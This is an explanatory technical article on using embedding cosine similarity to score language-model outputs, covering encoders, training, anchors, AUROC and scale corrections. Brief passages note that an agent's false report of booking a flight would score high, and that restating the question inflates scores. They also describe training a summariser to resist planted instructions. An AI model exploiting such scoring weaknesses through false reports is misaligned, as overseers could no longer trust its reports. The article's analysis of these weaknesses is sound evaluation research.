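# Embedding similarity as a measure of whether a model's output is plausible

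## What embeddings, proximity and plausibility mean

An embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that represents a piece of text. The model that produces it is called an encoder. Developers train encoders so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions, which makes embeddings useful for search and for grouping documents. For the same reason, developers can also use embeddings to judge what a language model has written. They embed the model's output and another text that it ought to resemble, then treat the closeness of the two vectors as a sign of quality. Any score computed this way is a proximity score, and the text that the output is compared with is its anchor.

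Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The correct answer is Canberra, but Sydney is a larger and more famous Australian city, and the answer has the form the question calls for. An incorrect output that shares the vocabulary, subject and form of a correct one is an on-topic error. These errors are harder to detect with proximity scores than an off-topic reply, such as one about baking bread.

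A program can check the answer to this question without a proximity score by searching for the word "Canberra" (though "Sydney, not Canberra" would pass). But no list of acceptable strings exists for a summary of a medical report, or for an explanation of why Australia built a new capital. People can judge such outputs, but slowly. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), three trained annotators checked each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries against its news article. Those 7,500 judgments covered only 500 of the 11,334 articles in the test set, because the full set would have cost too much. Embedding similarity is appealing mostly because it is much cheaper. Once a fairly small model has computed the embeddings of two texts, comparing them takes a few hundred multiplications.

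### From text to vector

EmbeddingGemma 2, an encoder that Google released in October 2026, handles images, audio and video as well as text. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model turns a text into a vector. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each. A transformer, here a stack of 24 processing layers, then revises each token's vector and can draw on all the others to do so. As a result, "capital" beside "Australia" gets a different vector from "capital" beside "investment". The model then averages the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, uses a linear projection to turn its 512 numbers into 768, and scales the result to length 1. A one-word answer and a document of several thousand tokens both become 768 numbers.

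Averaging is only one way to reduce many vectors to one. Alibaba's Qwen3 encoders, described in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), append an end marker to the text and keep the last layer's vector at that marker. This vector has between 1,024 and 4,096 entries, depending on the size of the model. Vectors from different encoders are generally not comparable, even when they have the same number of entries. The information is in a vector's direction relative to others from the same encoder.

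### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b it is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) divided by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for the same direction. Take four made-up embeddings with three numbers each:

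- the question about Australia's capital: (2, 1, 2)
- "Canberra": (2, 2, 1)
- "Sydney": (1, 2, 2)
- a sentence about baking bread: (2, −2, −1)

Each vector has length 3, since the squares of its entries add up to 9. The question and "Canberra" have dot product 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 27 degrees. The question and "Sydney" have dot product 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their similarity is also about 0.89. The question and the bread sentence have dot product 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, so their similarity is 0.

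The tie between the two cities is deliberate. Real encoders seldom produce exact ties or exact zeros, but the pattern to watch for is a wide gap between an answer and a stray remark, with little or no gap between the right city and the wrong one.

The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths. Doubling every entry in the vector for "Canberra", to (4, 4, 2), leaves the cosine at 0.89. If an encoder scales every vector to length 1, as EmbeddingGemma 2 does, the dot product equals the cosine.

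### How training decides what counts as close

Related texts end up close together because of contrastive training, which Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, describe as pulling semantically close texts together and pushing the rest apart. The training data are pairs, for instance a question and a passage that answers it. The encoder embeds both members of a pair along with some negatives, texts that do not belong with the question. Write s⁺ for the cosine similarity within the pair and s⁻ for the similarity between the question and a negative. Training then adjusts the encoder to lower this loss:

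loss = −log ( exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) )

The sum runs over the negatives, and τ, the temperature, is a small constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. For example, the question about Australia might have similarity 0.8 to its paired passage on Canberra, 0.6 to a passage on Sydney's harbour and 0.1 to a bread recipe. With τ at 0.1, the three exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 3, so the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Nearly all of that loss comes from the Sydney passage, so the next adjustment mostly moves that passage away from the question and has little effect on the recipe. This is why developers add hard negatives, texts that resemble a match without being one, to the random negatives taken from the other pairs in a batch.

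Wang and Isola (2020) proved in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that the contrastive loss splits into two parts as the number of random negatives grows without limit. One part reaches its best value only with alignment, when the members of a pair get the same vector. The other part favours uniformity, an even spread of all vectors over the sphere of unit-length vectors. The proof does not cover hand-picked hard negatives, but it shows how much the embeddings depend on the choice of pairs.

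The pairs used to train embedding models mostly show which texts are relevant to each other. For the Qwen3 encoders, Zhang and colleagues use a query, a relevant document and several irrelevant ones. They had a language model write about 150 million training pairs, then selected about 12 million with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for a second stage of training. A fluent passage with a false date could pass that filter as easily as an accurate one.

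A partial exception comes from Gao and colleagues, who also trained on data in which annotators had read a premise and written one sentence that must be true given the premise and one that must be false. Using the true sentences as partners gave a correlation of 84.9 (out of 100) with human ratings of sentence similarity, and adding the false ones as hard negatives raised it to 86.2. So an encoder can get some training against contradiction. But it learns from conflict between two texts, and a bare question makes no claim for an answer to contradict. When the researchers instead used the false sentences as partners, pulling each premise towards a sentence that contradicted it, the correlation was still 77.6. Presumably a sentence and its denial share so much subject matter that pairing them still teaches an encoder a good deal about similarity as people rate it.

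### On-topic, faithful, plausible, correct

People who call an output "good" may mean any of four things. An output is on-topic if it concerns the subject of the question and has the form of an answer. It is faithful if the source document supplied with the question supports it, even if that document is false. It is plausible, in the loosest sense, if it sounds like a fitting answer. It is correct if it is a true answer to the question.

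Suppose the language model receives the question about Australia along with a travel page whose author has mixed up Australia and Austria: "Vienna, the capital of Australia, is famous for its coffee houses."

| Output | On-topic | Faithful to the page | Sounds fitting | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | yes | no | yes | no |
| Vienna | yes | yes | no | no |
| Canberra | yes | no | yes | yes |

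Real systems also produce text that has some of these properties but not others. One summariser that Maynez and colleagues tested described Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor", which the article did not support, though the summary was fluent and about the right election. Another correctly added that the election was in 2016, although the article gave no year. How often such unsupported additions are true is less clear. Maynez and colleagues judged over 90% of the additions in their sample erroneous, whereas Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the content a summary could not have drawn from its source was factual. The share probably depends on the summariser, since in the earlier study the systems first trained on large bodies of general text made the highest proportion of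 true additions. Tests of faithfulness and correctness will therefore sometimes give opposite results for the same sentence.

### Two senses of "plausible"

In ordinary speech a plausible claim may be one that sounds right or one that is probably true, and the two meanings slide into each other easily. Research usage often fixes on the former. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct. (The survey concerns explanations of a model's behaviour, and there "faithful" means true to the model's internal workings, which has nothing to do with source documents.)

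The mathematical model in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides plausible strings into valid ones and errors, so a string can be plausible and still be wrong. In the paper's opening example, a language model was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Any date would be equally plausible as an answer, and 364 of the 365 are wrong.

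Birthdays are an extreme case. Often an answer that fits the question is more likely to be true than one that doesn't, because most wrong answers don't fit at all. But the more wrong answers fit, the weaker the evidence that a fitting answer is true. A question about the capital of Australia has a handful of tempting wrong answers, while one about a drug dose or a line of computer code may have very many.

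Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, applies the "sounds fitting" sense of plausibility to embeddings. His plausibility region for a question is the set of embeddings of all topically appropriate responses. A response is topically appropriate if it shares vocabulary, named entities and syntactic frame with well-grounded responses, whether or not it is true. If the question is what Australia's capital is, "Sydney" lies inside the region, next to "Canberra". Marín distinguishes three types of error. In the first, the response is closer to the question than to the source document it should have used. In the second, it is outside the region, as when a model invents an institution. In the third, it is inside the region but false. He argues, as a working hypothesis rather than a theorem, that angles between embeddings cannot separate errors of the third type from correct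 answers.

The definition is useful but has two limitations. It identifies the region by features of the text and gives no distance at which the region ends, so a program cannot directly check whether a response is inside it. A response outside the region can also sound right to a person. Marín counts fabricated mechanisms as outside the region, but a fabricated account of how a medicine works may convince any reader who is not a pharmacologist.

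### Anchors, and the assumption they share

Proximity scores differ mainly in the anchor, which is what the output is compared with. The anchor can be the goal or question, in which case the score measures how closely the output keeps to what the user wanted. It can also be trusted reference material, such as an answer written by an expert or the source document for a summary, or other outputs, typically ones that have already scored well on another test.

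All these uses rely on the assumption that outputs close to something good are also good. The assumption can fail because the anchor is bad, as with the travel page above. It can also fail with a perfect anchor, if the encoder places texts close together for reasons unrelated to what makes the anchor good. For example, an expert's answer is good because it is true, but an output may be close to it only because both discuss Australian cities. The assumption is even weaker when the anchor is a question, because a question has no truth value that a nearby output could share.

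### Measuring whether a score separates right from wrong

Whether the assumption holds for a given encoder, anchor and task is something to measure. The usual method is to collect outputs that people have already marked correct or wrong, score them all, and see how well the scores sort them. Take ten outputs, again with made-up scores:

| Marked by people as | Proximity scores |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.60 |
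| Wrong | 0.90, 0.79, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Five correct and five wrong outputs make 25 pairs. The correct output at 0.92 scores above all five wrong ones, those at 0.88 and 0.81 score above four each, the one at 0.74 scores above three, and the one at 0.60 scores above two. The correct output therefore scores higher in 18 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. Perfect separation would give 1, and guessing would give 0.5. Swapping the labels would give 0.28. A value that low means that wrong outputs tend to score higher than correct ones, as Marín reports for answers that repeat popular misconceptions.

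AUROC involves no cut-off, but a working detector needs one. If it flags everything below 0.75 as wrong, it catches three of the five wrong outputs and also flags two correct ones, those at 0.74 and 0.60. The false alarm rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of correct outputs that the detector flags, here two out of five, or 40%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.58 reduces the false alarm rate to zero, but the detector then catches only two of the wrong outputs. With either cut-off, it passes the wrong output at 0.90, which scores higher than four of the five correct ones.

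## Computing the score and making its scale interpretable

The scores in that example were fictional. To compute real ones, a developer chooses an encoder and decides whether to embed whole outputs or pieces of them. The developer then embeds the texts, scales every vector to length 1, and takes cosines with the anchor, combining them into one number if there are several. The developer's choices in these steps can change a score far more than a false sentence in the output does.

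### Choosing an encoder

Most developers start from a public leaderboard, usually that of MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that MTEB fixes the datasets, task types and metrics, so the scores of different encoders can be compared directly. Schechter Vera and colleagues count 162 tasks of ten types in its multilingual, English and code suites. In retrieval tasks, the relevant documents should be closest to the query, and in semantic similarity tasks, the cosines should rise and fall with human ratings. Other types include classification, clustering and matching sentences with their translations. None of the ten types tests whether an encoder can tell true answers from false ones. The usual metrics for retrieval and similarity depend only on the order of the scores, so an encoder can rank first even if all its cosines lie between 0.7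 and 0.9.

The largest of Microsoft's Harrier encoders, with 27 billion parameters, ranked first on the multilingual leaderboard when the Bing team released it. The table in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* lists KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Google's gemini-embedding-001 in the next four places. Its "zero-shot" column gives the share of the benchmark that a model did not train on. That share is 78% for Harrier and 99% for the last three models, so some of Harrier's lead may come from having trained on more of the benchmark. Oldridge (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, claims that Nvidia's newest family of encoders and rerankers had the best results on RTEB, a retrieval-only benchmark, as of 30 November 2026.

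Small gaps near the top of such tables mean little. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese, ranks 93 encoders by their mean score over 22 tasks. Gemini-embedding-001 leads with 0.682, and random vectors score 0.18. When the benchmark's developers resampled the tasks to test which differences held up, they could separate 78.7% of all pairs of encoders but only about 3% of neighbours in the ranking. The order also depends on the type of task. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) reports that MTEB's creators found no model that dominated across all task types. It therefore makes sense to compare encoders on the task type closest to the planned use, which is retrieval if the anchor is a question and semantic similarity if it is another answer.

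Smaller encoders need less compute, which matters when scoring millions of outputs, and they perform nearly as well as larger ones. Jina AI reports a score of 71.7 on MTEB's English suite for its 677-million-parameter *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026), and EmbeddingGemma 2 scores 68.5 with 271 million parameters.

The encoder's version and settings have to stay fixed, because a change to either makes old scores and stored anchors useless. For example, users of an encoder hosted by Cloudflare can either average the token vectors or take the vector of one special token, and the two settings give incompatible embeddings (Cloudflare, *bge-base-en-v1.5*). Switching encoders can also change which anchor is nearest to an output. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2024) compared 19 encoders on five retrieval datasets and found that the overlap between two encoders' closest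 passages varied widely.

### Whole outputs, sentences or claims

Embedding the whole output takes one pass and keeps the context that gives each sentence its meaning. However, the embedding model truncates text that exceeds its input limit, and each sentence has less effect on the embedding as the text gets longer.

Every encoder has a maximum input length, and software often truncates longer text without warning. For 16 of the 19 encoders that Caspari and colleagues compared, the limit was 512 tokens, or roughly 380 English words. After truncation, such an encoder gives the same vector to two 900-word answers that differ only in the last paragraph, even if one reaches the right conclusion and the other the wrong one. Newer encoders accept more text. Gemini Embedding 2 takes 8,192 tokens, four times as many as its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Google unifies text, image, video,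 and audio in a single vector space*. The larger Qwen3 encoders take 32,768.

A higher limit does nothing about dilution. If an encoder averages token vectors, each sentence counts roughly in proportion to its length, so a short false sentence in a long text has little weight. Suppose a reference text about Canberra has n sentences, and an output repeats all of them except one: it says that Parliament moved there in 1972, when the correct year is 1927. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the embedding of a text as the average of its sentence embeddings, each of length 1. Any two different sentences in the text have cosine r, because they share a subject. The false sentence has cosine x with the one it replaces and r with all the others. Then

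cos(output, reference) = 1 − (1 − x) / (n + n(n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5 and x = 0.9, the cosine depends on the length of the text as follows:

| Sentences in each text | Cosine of output and reference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.983 |
| 10 | 0.998 |
| 30 | 0.9998 |

One false sentence among nine true ones lowers the score by 0.002. The drop shrinks roughly with the square of the number of sentences, because the embeddings of sentences on one subject add up along a shared direction, and the false sentence's embedding mostly points in that direction too. Even a sentence about baking bread, with an embedding perpendicular to all the others, would only lower the ten-sentence score to 0.984.

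In a real encoder, the sentences also influence one another's token vectors, so the numbers will differ. Published evidence of dilution is easier to find for video than for text. When Schechter Vera and colleagues doubled the tokens per image from 280 to 560, the score of an intermediate version of EmbeddingGemma 2 on video tasks fell from 48.5 to 46.5. They think such long inputs probably dilute both the attention and the averaged vectors.

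The alternative is to embed each sentence separately. The false sentence then scores 0.90, and the other nine score 1. But a sentence taken out of its text can lose its subject. For example, "It moved there in 1927" doesn't identify what moved or where. Some developers therefore have a language model rewrite the output as self-contained claims, such as "The Australian Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927". This also separates true and false claims that were in the same sentence. It requires an extra model call per output, and the rewriting model may drop or alter a claim. Smaller units stop the rest of the text from hiding an error, but they don't make the encoder more sensitive to it, so the sentence with the wrong year still gets a high score of 0.90.

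### From vectors to one score

Some encoders take a short instruction, or prefix, before each text. EmbeddingGemma 2 has one prefix for search queries and another for documents. The prefix changes the vector, so every output needs the same one. Scaling all vectors to length 1 after embedding matters most if the developer later averages them, since longer vectors would otherwise count for more in the average.

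Comparing each of ten output sentences with each of ten reference sentences gives 100 cosines. A common way to reduce them is to keep only the highest cosine for each output sentence, on the grounds that one supporting reference sentence is enough. (BERTScore, an older metric, does this with tokens.) In the Canberra example, the ten remaining numbers have a mean of 0.99, a minimum of 0.90 and a maximum of 1.

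The minimum suits outputs that a single error would ruin, such as a dosage instruction. But it also drops for harmless sentences with no counterpart in the reference, like "Here is a short history," and longer outputs have more of these. If each correct sentence independently has a 5% chance of scoring below 0.6 because of unusual wording, the minimum will be below 0.6 for 40% of correct ten-sentence outputs and 79% of correct thirty-sentence ones. The mean varies less but, as the example shows, a single bad sentence is almost as hard to detect from the mean as from the averaged vector.

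When an output has several alternative anchors, the highest similarity is usually the right score to use, since an output that matches one of five acceptable answers need not resemble the other four. However, the highest similarity tends to rise with the number of anchors, so an output compared with twenty anchors has an advantage over one compared with five.

Length can affect a score in many ways, so its effect can be mistaken for a difference in quality. Marín guarded against this in his test data by keeping each false answer within 20% of the length of the corresponding correct answer.

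### Why a raw cosine has no fixed meaning

Whether a score of 0.80 is high depends on the scores the encoder gives to unrelated texts. If 768-dimensional embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, about two thirds of unrelated pairs would have cosines within 0.036 of 0. Many models' embeddings are far from evenly spread. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, showed that the word vectors inside three earlier language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, were highly anisotropic. They occupied a narrow cone, so even unrelated words had high cosines.

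Those vectors represented words in context and came from models not trained to embed whole texts, but newer models can show the same pattern. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, compared about 80,000 English words with one another and found that many large language models gave random pairs higher cosines than older encoders did. They then subtracted the average vector from every vector, which should remove any direction they all share. This brought the typical cosine near zero for the embedding models ADA-002 (OpenAI) and Gecko (Google). It only reduced the inflation for the text generators LLaMA and Mistral, and increased it for three of the older models.

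A more fundamental objection comes from Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied the linear models that recommender systems use. Let X be a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Training looks for two matrices A and B such that XABᵀ is close to X, and the rows of B serve as embeddings of the items. One common objective is

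‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where the second term discourages large values. Both terms contain A and B only through the product ABᵀ. So one can multiply each column of A by any non-zero number and divide the matching column of B by the same number, and neither the predictions nor the objective will change. The angles between items do change. Take two items with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Stretching the first axis by 3 gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), with cosine 0.8. Stretching the second instead gives (1, 3) and (1, −3), with cosine −0.8. All three versions make the same predictions, so nothing in the training favours one of these cosines over the others. With another common penalty, which applies to XA and B separately, the stretch is no longer free and the cosines are unique.

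This argument does not carry over directly to modern sentence encoders. The contrastive loss is a function of the cosines themselves, so stretching an axis would usually change the loss. Steck and colleagues in fact suggest training on cosine similarity as a remedy. But there is still some freedom left, and it affects precisely the level of the scores. Take any encoder with unit-length vectors, multiply every vector by √(1 − c) and append the same extra entry, √c, to each. The vectors still have length 1, and a pair that had cosine s now has

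s′ = (1 − c)s + c

With c = 0.5, the similarities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 from the earlier training example become 0.9, 0.8 and 0.55. If the developer also halves the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05, the contrastive loss stays at 0.13, because it depends only on the differences between similarities divided by the temperature. The two encoders rank all pairs of texts in the same order, but the Sydney passage scores 0.6 with one and 0.8 with the other.

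Some developers now add loss terms that constrain the scale of similarity scores. For EmbeddingGemma 2, Schechter Vera and colleagues penalise the squared dot product of random pairs, which pushes the cosine similarity of unrelated texts towards 0. They also add small penalties on the similarities of matching pairs and hard negatives, to calibrate absolute scores for tasks that need a cut-off. This should make the encoder's scale easier to interpret, but it doesn't put other encoders on the same scale.

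Marín's measurements show how much the scales can differ. He had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory and paired each made-up answer with a verified one. He also had a language model write false answers to the same questions, and drew 500 pairs from HaluEval, an older benchmark whose false answers came from ChatGPT. The table gives the average cosine between the correct and the false answer.

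| Encoder | False answer by a person | False answer by a language model | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| gte-small | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The same 212 pairs have an average cosine of 0.72 under all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.92 under gte-small, though both encoders produce vectors of 384 entries. A cosine of 0.75 is above average for a person's false answer under all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Under gte-small, it is below average even for HaluEval, where the correct and false answers are much less alike. The two encoders sorted answers equally well despite this difference, as each placed the verified answer closer to the question than the person's made-up one for 69.3% of the questions.

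### Three ways to correct the scale

**Threshold and rescale.** Choose a baseline t, set every score at or below it to zero, and stretch the rest:

corrected score = (s − t) / (1 − t)

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for a training reward that compares Tibetan translations and headlines with references. The baseline, t, is the similarity the model had reached after a short first round of training, so only improvement beyond that level produces a reward. With t = 0.60, a score of 0.80 becomes (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.50.

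If t equals c, the formula exactly reverses the compression caused by the shared entry. Real encoders differ in more complicated ways, but the formula can still help. Setting t = 0.70 for gte-small lowers its score for the human-made pairs from 0.92 to 0.72, the same as all-MiniLM-L6-v2's. With the same t, gte-small scores 0.85 on the pairs with a language model's false answers, close to all-MiniLM-L6-v2's 0.86, but 0.26 on the HaluEval pairs, where all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scores 0.11. No baseline could make the scores of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2 match, because all-mpnet-base-v2 gives higher cosines to the human-made pairs and slightly lower ones to the HaluEval pairs.

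**Percentile rank.** Score a sample of known outputs with the same encoder and the same kind of anchor, then report the share of them that the new output beats, counting ties as half:

percentile rank = (number of lower scores + ½ × number of equal scores) / size of the sample

Of the ten outputs in the earlier AUROC example, six scored below 0.80, so an output scoring 0.80 has a rank of 0.60. Against the five correct outputs alone, its rank is 0.40. The rank is easy to explain, and it does not depend on whether the encoder's cosines run from 0 to 1 or from 0.7 to 0.9. But it does depend on the sample. Ten outputs are far too few in practice, since the rank can then change only in steps of 0.1, and the sampled outputs should resemble the new one in task and length. If most of them are bad, a high rank does not show that the new output is good.

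**Subtracting similarity to generic text.** Some of an output's similarity to its anchor comes from being the same sort of text. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trains a language model to summarise citizens' opinions as a consensus statement, even if someone has planted instructions for the model among them. The anchor is the statement produced without the attack. For the generic text he averages the embeddings of 3,000 randomly chosen statements on other occasions, and the reward is

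corrected score = 2 × (cos(output, anchor) − cos(output, generic))

An output with cosine 0.80 to its anchor and 0.55 to the generic vector scores 2 × (0.80 − 0.55) = 0.50. Doubling the difference is meant to spread scores over a range from about 0 to 1. Scores covered that range in practice, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. The top of the scale also varies by question. A perfect copy of the anchor scores 0.90 if the anchor's cosine with the generic vector is 0.55, but only 0.60 if that cosine is 0.70.

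Another part of the dissertation uses a relative correction that can easily exaggerate small differences. To turn a simulated lawmaker's written verdict into a rating from 1 to 5, Gudiño-Rosero compares it with five fixed sentences, from "It's very unlikely that I would agree with this" to "It's very likely that I would agree with this". He maps each cosine to (1 + cosine)/2. Because the five results tend to be close together, he subtracts the smallest from all of them before using them as weights for the ratings 1 to 5. Suppose the results are 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.88 and 0.86. The average rating is 3.0 without the subtraction and 3.9 with it. But values of 0.800, 0.801, 0.802, 0.804 and 0.803 also give 3.9 after the subtraction, although differences that small may well be noise.

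None of these corrections adds information about truth. Percentile rank keeps outputs in the same order, so the AUROC in the earlier example stays at 0.72. Thresholding and rescaling can lose information. With t = 0.60, the correct output at 0.60 ties at zero with two wrong outputs it previously outscored, and the AUROC falls to 0.68. Subtracting generic similarity can reorder outputs, and it may help where wrong answers tend to be vague. But it penalises vague true answers just as much and doesn't help with specific false ones. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" both score 0.80 and are equally close to generic text, they remain tied after all three corrections.

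## Scoring closeness to the goal or the question

The question is the easiest anchor to obtain, because it exists before the output and nobody has to write or check it. The developer takes the cosine between the question and the answer, using the encoder's query prefix for the question and its document prefix for the answer if it has them. Many encoders have trained on pairs of questions and passages, so an answer to the right question will usually score higher than an answer to a different one. But this anchor has a flaw that is obvious without an experiment.

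### The highest-scoring text is a copy of the anchor

Every text has a cosine of 1 with itself, the highest possible score. If the question and the answer get the same prefix, a reply that just repeats "What is the capital of Australia?" therefore gets the top score without answering the question. With separate prefixes, the copy would score somewhat below 1, but probably not below most real answers. Scoring against an expert's answer is safer in this respect, because a copy of a correct answer is also correct.

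Language models seldom repeat a question word for word, but they often restate it, as in "The capital of Australia is Canberra". To see the effect, treat the embedding of such an answer as the average of two embeddings of length 1, one for the question and one for the bare answer. If the bare answer has cosine s with the question, the restating answer has

cos = √((1 + s) / 2)

This is higher than s whenever s is below 1. With the made-up embeddings from the first section, the scores are:

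| Answer | On its own | After restating the question |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Sydney | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| The sentence about baking bread | 0 | 0.71 |

The wrong answer in a full sentence beats the right answer in one word, and restating the question rescues even the bread sentence.

Real encoders do something similar. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested eight search models on 250 factual questions, such as who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. For that question, one text repeated the game's name twice and then gave a sentence about its reviews. The other named the publisher in one sentence, among eight unrelated ones. The models scored the text with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8% of cases.

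The padding makes this test harsh because it dilutes the answer. In a fairer comparison, both texts opened with a sentence about the subject, and only one of those sentences contained the answer. Two of the better search encoders, Dragon+ and Dragon-RoBERTa, scored the text with the answer higher on average. Contriever, which had trained without labelled questions, scored the text without it higher. So an encoder can learn to score a text somewhat higher for containing the answer, but repeating the question's subject can easily have a larger effect on the score.

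Short answers don't always score lower. Fayyaz and colleagues also found that a sentence containing the answer scored higher alone than with the rest of its article attached. But that sentence named the subject of the question, which a bare "Canberra" or "1927" doesn't. "1927" could be the answer to thousands of questions. A developer who wants to compare long and short answers can first rewrite them all as full sentences, which removes the advantage of restating the question.

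### Generating questions from the answer

RAGAS, a set of automatic scores for systems that retrieve documents and answer from them, avoids comparing a question with an answer. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, compute its answer relevance score in three steps:

1. Show a language model the answer, without the original question, and ask it to generate n questions that the answer would fit.
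2. Embed the generated questions and the original one.
3. Average the cosines between the original question q and each generated question qᵢ.

answer relevance = (1/n) Σ cos(q, qᵢ)

Suppose the answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and three generated questions have cosine similarities of 0.98, 0.94 and 0.90 to the original question. The answer relevance is their average, 0.94. If the answer also gave Canberra's population and founding date, some of the generated questions would probably be about those, and the average would fall. It should also fall if the answer left out part of what the user asked for. Es and colleagues intend the score to penalise incomplete and redundant answers, and state that it does not consider factuality. The wrong answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would lead to much the same questions and a score of about 0.94.

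Answers that restate the question also keep some of their advantage, because the language model can reconstruct the question most easily when the answer repeats it. Given only "Canberra", the model might generate a question about where the Australian Parliament sits. An answer of "Yes" tells it almost nothing about the question.

To validate the score, Es and colleagues took 50 questions about recent events and had ChatGPT answer each one twice, once normally and once with an instruction to be incomplete. RAGAS gave the higher score to the answer human annotators preferred in 78% of cases. ChatGPT's own ratings from 0 to 10 matched the annotators' preference in 52% of cases, and its direct rankings of the two answers matched in 40%. With only 50 comparisons, the 78% could easily be ten points too high or too low. The test compared complete answers with incomplete ones, so it doesn't show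 how well the score detects false ones. *ARES* (2023), a rival system that creates language-model judges tailored to the application, reports beating RAGAS on answer relevance by an average of 14.4 percentage points.

Developers still use the method. *ragR* (2026), a package for the programming language R, includes it, with scores that can range from −1 to 1. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026) computes it with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whereas Es and colleagues used ADA-002, so scores from the two evaluations are not directly comparable. The chunking evaluation also combines relevance with a faithfulness score, so that a confident answer scores lower if the source doesn't support it.

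### Comparing a goal with the resulting state

An AI agent usually has a goal, and the developer wants to know whether the agent reached it. If the goal is "book a flight to Canberra" and the agent reports "I booked a flight to Canberra", the two texts will have a high cosine similarity whether or not the booking exists. "I could not book a flight to Canberra" would probably score nearly as high.

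An image of the final state is harder to fake than a written report of it. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot with CLIP, a pair of encoders that put images and captions in the same vector space. They described each goal in a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of that sentence and of each rendered image of the robot. A human rater watched 100 recordings per task and counted a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The robot succeeded in every recording for five of the eight tasks: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. Its success rate was 64% for putting its hands on its hips, and 0% for both standing on one leg and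 crossing its arms.

Much of what an image shows has nothing to do with the goal. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added a neutral baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot". Let s, g and b be the embeddings of the image, the goal and the baseline, all scaled to length 1, and let proj(s) be the point closest to s on the line through b and g. The reward becomes

reward = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α) s − g‖²

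With α = 0, the score is the ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1, only the image's position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" affects the score. Most values in between worked better than either extreme. Projecting onto this line serves the same purpose as subtracting similarity to generic text.

*Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a variant that uses the opposite of the goal instead of a neutral baseline. It subtracts the embedding of "close microwave" from that of "open microwave", and the embedding of the episode's first image from that of the current image, then takes the dot product of the two differences. This removes most of what the two instructions share, including the microwave. The method works because an action often has one obvious opposite. It is harder to apply to factual questions because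 they have many wrong answers, and a developer who could list them all would have little need for the score.

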